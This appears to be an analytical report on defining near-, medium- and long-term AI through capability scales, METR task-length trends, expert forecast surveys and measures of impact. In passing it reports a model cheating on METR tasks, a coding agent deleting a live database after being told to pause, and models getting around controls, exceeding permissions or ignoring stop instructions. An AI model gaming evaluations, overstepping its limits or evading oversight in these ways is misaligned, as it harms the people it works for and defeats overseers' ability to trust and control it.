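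To be rated at a given level, a general system has to reach that level on most cognitive tasks, but DeepMind's researchers left open which tasks to count. By late 2026 the strongest models belong near the top of the scale in mathematics and much lower in designing evaluations, so whether they are "competent" overall depends on which tasks are included. Aguilera Briones concluded that they were not, but relied on older evidence.

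*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, divides intelligence into a fixed list of ten abilities, including reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning, memory, vision and speed, and gives each a weight of 10%. A score of 100% counts as AGI. GPT-4, from March 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 57%. The strongest models of late 2026 would probably score higher.

These scores are a poor basis for predicting when AGI will arrive, because the ten abilities did not improve at the same rate. The total rose by 30 points in 29 months, and at that pace it would reach 100%, the score for AGI, early in 2029, about two years from now. But GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so further progress there can't add points, and it scored zero for storing new long-term memories, as GPT-4 had. If that trend continued, the memory score would stay at zero and the total would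 never reach 100%.

A higher threshold is a system that matches the best human experts. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei described "powerful AI" as smarter than a Nobel laureate across most relevant fields. It would prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and difficult software from scratch, and work alone on tasks that take days or weeks. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026. Because this threshold has several parts, systems can meet some of them years before the others. By the end of 2026, models were very strong in mathematics, but OpenAI's agents were finishing only about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help.

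The last candidate is automated AI research. OpenAI's goals describe the role AI would fill, first an intern and then a researcher, while Anthropic's threshold is based on the rate of progress. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic counts progress as dramatically accelerated once AI capabilities improve at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from automation rather than, for example, from buying more chips.

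Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks it already has. She relies on a study by METR colleagues that she was not involved in. They found that capabilities at Anthropic had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, probably in large part because of AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. If the true figure is 1.3, Anthropic is still some way from the threshold.

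Readers can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz adds that someone looking only at released models could still argue that the pace has not changed, apart from one jump. If a cut-off depends on unreleased systems, we may pass it before the public can tell.

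AI can also speed up research without taking over the researcher's role. Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress takes roughly a tenfold boost to each researcher's work, because progress also depends on computing power, which AI assistance doesn't increase. Anthropic's staff report a boost of about twelvefold. Yet a company could double its progress this way and still need a person to choose every project. It would have passed Anthropic's threshold but would not yet have an automated researcher by OpenAI's standard.

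### Measuring ability in hours of human work

All these scales have steps of uneven or unknown size, so none can show how fast AI is approaching a cut-off. METR's measure of task length, which was meant to do better, expresses what an AI system can do as the time a skilled person would need for the same work.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR measures a task's length by paying professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt it, then averaging the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times. The agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to that decline. The agent's 50% task length is where the curve crosses 50%, and METR finds the 80% length the same way.

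People often misread the result. A 50% task length of two hours refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. When the agent succeeds, it is usually several times faster than a person. The tasks are mostly technical and a computer can score them, so the measure does not cover every kind of two-hour job. The human times come from people new to the project, so they are closer to a new hire's times than an experienced employee's. A thousand one-hour sums do not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them separately.

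Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a page on an industry website, lists the values in METR's data file as of October 2026.

| Model | Release | 50% task length (95% interval) | 80% task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
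| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours |

The required success rate can change which model is ahead. At a 50% success rate, Claude Opus 4.6 can handle tasks almost twice as long as Gemini 3.1 Pro can, but at 80% Gemini 3.1 Pro handles the longer tasks. A cut-off such as "AI that can do a day's work" is therefore incomplete without a required success rate. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, comfortably passed an eight-hour cut-off at 50% but fell well short of it at 80%.

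METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because only 5 of the 228 tasks in its older set take people that long or longer. When METR (2026) enlarged the set in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or longer. The November update adds much longer tasks and, according to Newsroom America, finds that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

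Cheating is a newer problem. In June, METR tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model often cheated. The 50% task length is about 11 hours if runs with cheating count as failures, about 71 hours if METR leaves them out, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR considers none of these a robust measurement.

### From a task length to a date

Task length has one great advantage over the other scales, which is that it has grown at a fairly steady rate. If it doubles every D months, then anyone can convert a cut-off in hours into a date:

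date = now + D × log₂(target length / present length)

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the present length and the target, and multiplying it by D gives the time in months. Suppose the present length is 16 hours and the target is 167 hours, roughly a month of full-time work. This cut-off is realistic, since Sarma and colleagues advise governments to revise their longer timelines once AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own. The target is 10.4 times the present length, or 3.4 doublings. It is about 14 months away if D is 4 months and about 24 months away if D is 7 months.

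Both values of D come from METR. Seven months was its original estimate for 2019 to 2025. Its current fit for models since 2023 is 129 days, a little over 4 months, with a range from 104 to 158 days. Across that range, the answer varies from 12 to 18 months. The next table shows how the other inputs change the answer for the same target of 167 hours.

| Starting point | Present length | D | Time to 167 hours |
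|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 16 hours | 4 months | 14 months |
| Older trend | 16 hours | 7 months | 24 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview, low end of interval | 8.5 hours | 4 months | 17 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview, high end of interval | 55 hours | 4 months | 6 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview at 80% success | 3.1 hours | 4 months | 23 months |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating as failure | 11 hours | 4 months | 16 months |
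| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating runs left out | 71 hours | 4 months | 5 months |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating as success | Over 270 hours | 4 months | Already passed |

"Now" has to mean the date when the starting length was current. Claude Mythos Preview, with a length of about 16 hours, appeared in April 2026, so 14 months from its release is June 2027. Someone who treats 16 hours as today's level and starts counting in December 2026 gets February 2028, which is eight months too late.

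The formula underestimated the most recent progress. Task length rose from 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to 17.4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, or 1.8 doublings. That should have taken 7 months at the faster rate and 13 at the slower, but it took 5. Cotra (2026) made the same mistake in a public forecast, which she discusses in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January she expected a 50% task length of about 24 hours by the end of 2026, already more than the long-run trend implied. By early March, with Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, she thought her forecast was much too conservative. The intervals around these values are so wide that the apparent acceleration could be partly noise, but a forecaster who relied on a seven-month doubling time would have been slow to notice a real acceleration.

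*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), repeats METR's calculation with the uncertainty in the human times included. D changed by less than 10% in every variation. The task lengths were less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In the formula, that is 1.2 doublings, or about 5 months. Because the formula uses the logarithm of the present length, even a large error in that length has a limited effect, while an error in D multiplies the whole answer. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that could change D.

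Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether all doublings are equally hard. His reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten. Outside that range, difficulty rises more or less steadily with the logarithm of human time, as the formula requires. But models passed through the easy range around 2024, and METR's estimate of 129 days for D covers that period, so it may be somewhat too short for future progress.

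Faster AI research would have the opposite effect. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, starting from 4 months, the 167-hour target would be 12 months away instead of 14. Over ten doublings, the same change would shorten the wait from 40 months to 26. The formula is therefore more dependable for dating the next cut-off than for dating a distant one, such as the start of the long term.

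The most serious doubt is whether METR's task lengths carry over to ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR finds that agents do worse when tasks are messier or when scoring covers the overall quality of the work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use agents. At 80% success, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure for the same models and 41 times Google's. These ratios imply that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes.

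A factor of 33 is five doublings, so starting from real work would delay every date by 20 months even if D stayed the same. Naam argues that D is also longer. Some of the gap may come from the requests, since a researcher can ask for something that nobody could do, whereas METR chooses and checks its tasks. Naam also has almost no data from Anthropic, whose models may be ahead. Still, a lawmaker who hears that AI can do a day's work will think of office work rather than a test suite, and Naam's figures are more accurate for office work.

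### One model, many levels

In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, by solving five of the six problems. In November 2026, OpenAI published estimates of how well agents do ordinary research work. EconoTimes reports that the agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs a finished model for its users. Professional engineers routinely write such code, though few of them could win a gold medal at the Olympiad.

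Even tasks of the same length in the same field can differ in how reliably AI completes them. GPT-5 had a 50% task length of a little over two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% is therefore an average across tasks that GPT-5 handles very differently. Someone who knew which group a task belonged to could rely on GPT-5 for the first third and avoid using it for the second.

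The spread between fields is wider still. METR expects task lengths across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If two fields are a factor of a thousand apart and improve at the same rate, one reaches any given cut-off ten doublings after the other, which is more than three years if D is 4 months and nearly six if D is 7 months. A threshold such as "AI that can do a month of work alone" would therefore have no single date, even if everybody agreed on the measurements.

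Definitions of AGI treat this unevenness differently, often implicitly. Some expert surveys require the machine to outperform people at every task, so whether it qualifies depends on its worst ability. DeepMind's levels require only most tasks, so a system can be very bad at a few and still qualify. The ten-ability score is an average in which great strength in one area cannot make up for weakness in another. Newspapers tend to judge by the best ability, because achievements such as a gold medal are newsworthy. For the same models, the long term has already begun if the best ability is the standard, but may still be far off if the standard is every task.

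One option is to set the cut-off by a single named ability instead of general ability. Sarma and colleagues suggest triggers of this kind. They would have governments reconsider once AI can complete software projects of several weeks, or once it substantially automates more than half of AI research. Officials can watch for either without deciding what intelligence is, although the second depends on how one counts and on what companies disclose. But each trigger covers only the ability it names. A government that waits for AI to complete such software projects will learn little about when it can run a hospital ward or help someone make a weapon.

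## Is long-term AI simply the AI we are least certain about?

People often call a danger from AI "speculative" to explain why they treat it as long-term. The word covers at least four doubts, and a person can have any of them without the others. They may be unsure whether a system is possible, when it will come, what it will do once it exists, or whether work on it today can help. Calling a danger speculative therefore doesn't simply separate the AI we understand from the AI we are guessing about.

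### Four doubts in one word

Some AI researchers have doubted that superhuman AI is possible. In IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Stuart Russell writes that he finds this surprising. One of his examples is a report from the One Hundred Year Study, which Horvitz started.

Someone can also have no such doubt and still not know how the system would work. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) gives the example of Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist. In 1983 Vinge argued that a "singularity", a point at which technological progress becomes almost infinitely fast, was bound to come, even though nobody could yet predict the technical process that would lead to it. Despite his certainty, the singularity would have been about as distant as anything can be on a scale of feasibility.

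Doubt about what a system will do is another kind of uncertainty, and an earlier arrival date would not settle it. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked AI researchers how good or bad the results of human-level AI would be. About 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Most of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

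Uncertainty about an AI system does not disappear once the system exists. Claude Opus 4 was near-term by any definition when Anthropic released it, but the company was still unsure what the model could help people do.

The scales of certainty used by Baum and by Prunkl and Whittlestone leave out the fourth doubt, whether work today can help, but the best-known dismissal of long-term AI is based on that doubt.

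### Andrew Ng and overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, who taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before moving to the Chinese search company Baidu, said in a 2015 interview (Splinter, *The case against killer robots*) that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Mars might one day have too many people, and they might be dying of pollution, he said, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now".

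Ng thought evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, and he repeated this in 2017, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017). He also thought human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms and ideas. He concluded that worrying about evil AI now was not useful, though he did not say that dangerous AI was impossible. In another version of the remark, which Prunkl and Whittlestone quote, he asks how anyone could productively worry about overpopulation on Mars when nobody has set foot there.

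The comparison with Mars assumes that the problem would give plenty of warning. A colony would fill up slowly, and its inhabitants could track their numbers and start planning decades before they ran out of room. But people who worry about superintelligence mostly think the first serious mistake might be impossible to undo. If they are right, waiting until the problem is visible is a bad plan, however far off it is. They would still need to name something useful to do in the meantime, and in 2015 that was hard.

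Research on the risks of advanced AI has become easier because there are now systems to study. Researchers can test whether a model cheats, whether it can help somebody make a weapon and how long it can work alone, though they may learn little from this about a superintelligence. Someone who agrees with Ng that evil AI is centuries away can therefore reject his conclusion that it is too early to work on the problem.

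### Etzioni's survey and the reply

In March 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, asked 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when they thought we would achieve superintelligence. His one-question survey quoted Bostrom's definition, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 fellows replied. None expected superintelligence within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% expected it in more than 25 years, and 25% thought it would never come.

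Etzioni concluded that experts did not see superintelligence as a threat to humanity, but he had not asked them about threats. He inferred it from the fact that 92.5% of them thought superintelligence was more than 25 years away or would never arrive. He called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and argued that we don't need to consider something that distant a threat now.

Dafoe and Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, accepted the dates. They pointed out that Bostrom's own surveys gave similar ones, and that Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years". But they rejected the premise that a distant risk can be ignored, writing that the same logic would have us ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. They also noted that Bostrom had surveyed the 100 most cited AI researchers, and that more than half of those who replied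 gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity.

This reply succeeds against Etzioni's conclusion, because a late date does not make something harmless, and Bostrom had written that his case did not depend on a breakthrough being near. Etzioni published a short response that apologised for quoting an insult to Bostrom and listed three points of agreement, but did not defend the 25-year horizon.

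The reply is weaker as a case for starting work in 2016. For that, Dafoe and Russell needed to show that superintelligence is possible, that it could be catastrophic and that early work would reduce the danger. They offered expert opinion on the first two points but very little support for the third. The comparison with climate change doesn't supply that support, because climate scientists can measure the warming and say what would slow it. In 2016 nobody could name a step that would reduce the danger from superintelligence in the way that burning less coal slows warming.

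Their other historical example concerns timing. On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting energy from atoms "moonshine", and less than 24 hours later Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. This is a good reason not to rely on an expert who says something will never happen, and a reason to be careful with every survey of experts, including Bostrom's.

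Etzioni's position was milder than his headline. He told Inverse that malevolent AI was reasonable to think about on a scale of 50 or 100 years, but not urgent. That left little disagreement about dates. Prunkl and Whittlestone conclude that the two sides differed more over how important the risk was and whether anyone could usefully work on it, and the texts support this.

### Why a date needs a probability

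Another weakness of Etzioni's survey was that each expert could give only one answer. An expert who saw a 40% chance of superintelligence within 25 years and one who saw a 1% chance would both have chosen "more than 25 years", even though the first might have been very worried.

A more informative forecast spreads the probability across possible years. Forecasters usually give the chance that a system will exist by each date, which cannot fall as the dates get later. The median is the year in which that chance reaches 50%.

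Suppose a hypothetical system has a 10% chance of existing by 2029, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2080. If near-term AI means AI that arrives within ten years, by the end of 2036, then the system is near-term judged by its 10% date, about three years away, but long-term judged by its median date, about fourteen years away. Both labels are valid and follow from the same forecast.

A definition by date therefore has to name a probability as well as a year. If F(t) is the chance that the system exists by year t, the rule is:

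a system is near-term if F(now + N) ≥ p

Here N is the number of years and p is the probability that the speaker requires. In the example, if the chance rises evenly between 2029 and 2040, it reaches about 35% at the end of 2036, so the system is near-term only for speakers who set p at or below that figure. Someone guarding against a disaster will probably want a low p, while a company that has to recover its investment will want a high one.

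The most likely year is yet another date. In the example, it comes before the median because the chance rises by almost 4 percentage points a year in the 2030s but by only 1 point a year after 2040. This difference caused confusion about *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years. Many readers took the title for the date by which the team expected AGI. The team later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

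Long-term AI is not simply the AI we are least certain about. How distant a system is depends on when it is likely to arrive, while our uncertainty about it depends on how widely the probability is spread. An air force might be almost sure that a particular targeting system will enter service between 2044 and 2046, because it has ordered the aircraft, so the system is distant but hardly speculative. Another system might have an even chance of working next year and otherwise never work. It is highly uncertain, but it counts as near-term if the threshold is p = 50%.

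Distance in time and uncertainty tend to go together, since more can go wrong with a forecast over 40 years than over four. That is probably why people use "long-term" and "speculative" interchangeably. But this habit hides the chance of early arrival when a forecast covers a wide range of dates. If an AI system has a 10% chance of arriving by 2029, its arrival by then is a near-term possibility, even though it is uncertain.

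### How wording moves the date

The largest survey of AI researchers shows the same gap between an early 10% date and a late median. Grace and colleagues published the final version in October 2025, but the 2,778 respondents answered in October 2023. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still described it as the most recent large expert survey, so anyone who cites it as the current view is citing three-year-old opinions.

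The researchers asked when machines could outdo human workers at every task ("high-level machine intelligence") and in every occupation ("full automation of labour"). In both cases respondents had to judge when this would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. Earlier surveys in 2016 and 2022 used almost the same questions.

| | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
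| High-level machine intelligence, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Full automation of labour, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The 69-year gap between the two 2023 medians is hard to justify. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the gap. They mention that respondents asked about labour had first considered four occupations, including surgeon and AI researcher, and then named a job that would be among the last to be automated. Picturing a surgeon may make automation seem further off than reading the word "task" does.

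A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. Half the respondents gave years for fixed probabilities ("when will there be a 50% chance?"), and the other half gave probabilities for fixed years ("how likely is it within 20 years?"). For high-level machine intelligence, the median was 17 years away in the first group and 34 years away in the second. Etzioni's 25-year horizon falls between the two, so the same population of experts would put the same machine on either side of it depending on the wording of the question.

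The published curve also combines each expert's uncertainty with disagreement among experts, because Grace and colleagues average the curves of individual respondents. The blog Slate Star Codex pointed out that several experts in the 2016 survey were practically certain of human-level AI by 2035, while others gave it a 20% chance or less by 2100. The average of two such forecasts looks like the forecast of one very unsure person, although the first expert had almost no doubt. The average alone therefore doesn't show whether a wide spread comes from uncertainty or disagreement.

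### The forecasts of 2026

Newer forecasts differ even more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the April and May answers of a panel that included AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. For this panel, AGI meant a commercial system that costs at most five times as much as human labour and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.

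The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters said 2047.

The 2050 date is easy to misquote because it leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Multiplying the forecast's probabilities by 80% to account for this gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, with even odds around 2057. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from separate questions, but they show that doubt about whether AGI will arrive can make the even-odds date several years later.

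The *AI 2027* group expects something similar much sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave a 35–65% chance in November that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. They also think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

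Differences in definition can't explain most of this gap. Lifland and colleagues' milestone requires AI to beat top experts, which is harder than beating the 90th percentile, yet their date is decades earlier. The institute's conditions on price and on agreement among the panel might add a few years. Some of the rest is due to timing, because METR published its estimate of how much AI has sped up research at Anthropic in October, after the panel had answered.

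That estimate was the biggest reason the group changed its dates, which had been moving all year. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", a weaker milestone, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he still gave only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Three months later the whole group thought 2027 was likely. If near-term means "more likely than not within two years", the superhuman researcher became near-term that autumn because forecasters changed their minds.

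Lifland and colleagues support the new date with several calculations, which give dates between February 2027 and mid-2028. Most of these calculations start from METR's estimate or Anthropic's own figures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The group published quickly and warns that the modelling may contain errors, though it doubts that they would change the main conclusion.

### How well have confident predictions done?

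Predictions of rapid change have a long history of failure. Fisher and Severini describe how the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction and concluded in 1909 that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. I.J. Good and Marvin Minsky predicted thinking machines too early. AI researchers have also pushed back their forecasts for many smaller milestones. Of 18 tasks from the 2016 survey, such as folding laundry or writing a bestseller, respondents in 2023 gave later dates for 15 than the 2016 respondents had.

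Cautious predictions have had some success. None of Etzioni's respondents expected superintelligence within ten years, and it had not arrived when that period ended in March 2026. High-level machine intelligence did not arrive by 2025 either, but respondents to the 2016 survey had given it only a 10% chance of doing so, so this does not show that their forecast was wrong.

Probabilities are hard to check because one event can't show whether a forecast of 10% was right. Checking them takes many forecasts with known outcomes, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of these among the field's main weaknesses. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive don't help, because the answer would be known only once it arrived. Forecasts about the next year or two are easier to check, and in 2026 several of them turned out to have underestimated the pace of progress.

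When the Forecasting Research Institute's survey began on 20 April, the longest tasks AI could complete with 80% success were 1.5 hours long. The median expert expected that length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, so most of the growth experts had expected over eight months appeared in less than three weeks. The same experts gave even odds of reaching eight hours by 2030. If METR's trend continued from February's 1.5 hours, it would reach eight hours between December 2026 and July 2027.

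Even forecasters who expected rapid progress were surprised. Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's estimate that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic to about 1.7 times its past rate. In August, even using the boldest version of their model, they had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at less than 4%. They treat this as a sign that their model was wrong, although events with a 4% chance do sometimes happen.

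The largest miss was in mathematics. The 2023 survey asked when AI would solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, without further human input. Respondents expected the chance of this to reach 50% later than 2047, their date for high-level machine intelligence. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems, which he had found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Alpöge guided the approach for much of the way, so the result doesn't meet the survey's condition about human input, but it came more than twenty years before the date respondents had given.

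## How do impact and urgency change which AI counts as near or long term?

Impact and urgency, the last two of Baum's six dimensions, can put an AI system in a different period from the one its forecast arrival date suggests. People may not feel the system's effects until years after it arrives, and they may need to start preparing years before.

### Three ways to measure impact

*Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* uses the simplest measure of impact, which is the effect of each period's AI on the society of its own time. If AI keeps getting more capable and people keep giving it more important work, near-term AI will have the mildest effects and long-term AI the most extreme. The paper also describes two other measures. One gives future effects less weight, either by discounting them, as economists often do in cost-benefit analysis, or by counting only people who are alive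 today. The other adds up the effects of each period's AI on its own period and every later one, so it includes the lasting effects of today's systems.

Invented numbers can show how much the choice matters. Suppose the medium term begins in 20 years and the long term in 50. Suppose also that near-term AI has an impact of 10 on the near term, 20 on the medium term and 40 on the long term. Medium-term AI has an impact of 20 on the medium term and 35 on the long term, and long-term AI has an impact of 50 on the long term.

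| Measure | Near-term AI | Medium-term AI | Long-term AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on its own period | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| The same, discounted at 5% a year | 10 | 7.5 | 4.4 |
| The same, counting only people alive today | 10 | 16 | 15 |
| Effect on its own and all later periods | 70 | 55 | 50 |

The third row assumes that people alive today make up 80% of the population when the medium term begins and 30% when the long term begins. Long-term AI ranks first in the top row and last in two of the others. Medium-term AI ranks first if only people alive today count, because most of them will live to see it.

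Discounting reverses the order here only because the long term is 50 years away. If the medium term began in two years and the long term in five, the discounted figures would be 10, 18 and 39, and long-term AI would rank first again. Someone who gives long-term AI little weight because they discount the future is therefore also assuming it will arrive late, an assumption several forecasters gave up in 2026.

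Adding up lasting effects requires deciding which AI systems caused them. Developers use today's AI to build tomorrow's, so the effects of later systems could also count as effects of today's. If they do, and if those effects are mostly harmful or mostly beneficial, near-term AI will always have the largest total, because every later system descends from it.

Of the three measures, only the effect on a period's own society works for defining the terms. Even this measure works only if the periods have already been fixed, because it compares near-term AI with near-term society. If long-term AI meant the AI with the largest total effect over time, the chatbots of 2026 might qualify. A cut-off based on impact alone would have to include a specific size of impact, as the definition of transformative AI does. The other two measures are more useful for deciding which AI deserves attention.

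### The lasting effects of present systems

Prunkl and Whittlestone separate the power of a system from the timing of its effects by plotting the two on a grid. The horizontal axis runs from current capabilities to much more advanced ones, and the vertical axis runs from immediate impacts to those far in the future. They put the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of existing AI, in the bottom left corner. They put the Centre for the Governance of AI, then at Oxford, at the top, across the whole range of capabilities.

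They place most of their own research in the upper left, which covers the later effects of present and somewhat more advanced systems, because they thought others had neglected it. Anyone who divides the field into present problems and superintelligence is likely to miss this area. Their questions include whether injustices caused by current algorithms could make inequality permanent, and how applications that need a lot of personal data might change people's expectations of privacy.

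Chatbots have since added many examples to that category. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, argue that developers train chatbots for the wrong time frame. Developers commonly ask people to rate or compare a model's answers, then train the model to produce the kind they prefer. This works well if what users like now is also good for them later. Denton and colleagues, who work at Google, think it often isn't, and review research on four areas where the two can differ: thinking skills, relationships, emotions, and people's sense of identity and control over their lives.

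A year-long study of cancer specialists found that AI first made them more productive but gradually eroded the expertise they need to check its work. A chatbot that always takes the user's side can be comforting, but studies found that such flattery makes people less willing to accept responsibility for a conflict or repair the relationship. However, chatbot companions can reduce chronic loneliness among people who already have a moderate social network.

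The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by Chinese and international experts, describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 secondary-school students, which gives stronger evidence because it had a comparison group. An AI tutor that could directly give answers improved the students' practice results in mathematics. When they lost access to it, they scored about 17% lower in examinations than students who had not used AI. A single score for "impact" would hide the difference between the tutor's immediate benefit and its later harm.

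None of this shows that the damage lasts for decades. The students may have caught up, and even a year is short compared with the distant future Prunkl and Whittlestone had in mind. Denton and colleagues also cite stronger evidence for effects on individuals than for effects on society. For instance, their warning that people who get answers on demand will contribute less to shared knowledge is based on researchers' expectations.

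Training a system to optimise for later outcomes would not necessarily help either. Companies that recommend videos and posts once optimised for clicks, then moved to longer-term measures such as whether users kept coming back, which addicted users also do.

### AI beyond any present decision-maker

Prunkl and Whittlestone's interest in this middle ground came partly from legal scholars. In *Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context*, Parson, Re and colleagues (2019) introduced a project at the UCLA law school to study the gap between immediate concerns and existential risk. They defined medium-term AI mainly by its role in society.

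At the lower border, Parson and colleagues ask whether AI fits into a decision that a person or organisation already makes. Near-term AI does, advising or replacing a driver, a pharmacist, a court or a company board while the decision stays much the same. They think AI works this way now because such products are easy to sell, and they see no reason for it to continue.

Medium-term AI operates on a larger scale, which could take three forms. It might do a familiar job so widely that the people now in charge lose power. It might control outcomes that no single actor decides today, such as those of a market. Or it might do things that nobody does now. One example is AI that coordinates economic activity on a larger scale than any present company.

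Medium-term AI falls below the upper border because it is "not self-directed or independently volitional" and people still largely control its development and use. Baum objected to both borders. He thought near-term AI arguably already operated on a large scale, and he pointed out that long-term AI would not necessarily escape human control.

Most business agents of 2026 are near-term by the lower border. The World Internet Conference describes agents that fill in forms, run code and coordinate several pieces of software within limits their owners set, all of which employees did before. In July 2025, an agent on a coding platform deleted a company's live database although the user had asked it to pause changes, a serious failure that a careless engineer could also have caused.

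Which AI counts as near or long term may change if we count all the copies of a model together. A bank that uses a model to assess loans is making an ordinary decision with a new tool. But if a thousand banks use the same model, one fault can affect all of them, although no bank decided to create that risk. The Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, found in 2025 that generative AI depends on a few suppliers of chips, cloud services and pretrained models. Parson and colleagues don't specify whether "scale" refers to one use of a system or to all of them.

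There is a stronger case that cybersecurity has crossed the lower border. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), writes that Claude Mythos Preview "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". People have long searched software for flaws, but a model that can do it quickly and cheaply could shift power between attackers and defenders, which fits the first of Parson's three forms. Amodei's company makes the model, so he isn't a neutral judge of its importance. The World Internet Conference also sees large gains in finding and exploiting flaws, but adds that models cannot yet carry out a whole attack on a well-defended target by themselves.

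The upper border is harder to apply. The World Internet Conference cites an incident in which an OpenAI model got around controls and affected real infrastructure. At Anthropic, badly configured tests let models reach outside systems. In simulations, some models have exceeded their permissions or ignored instructions to stop.

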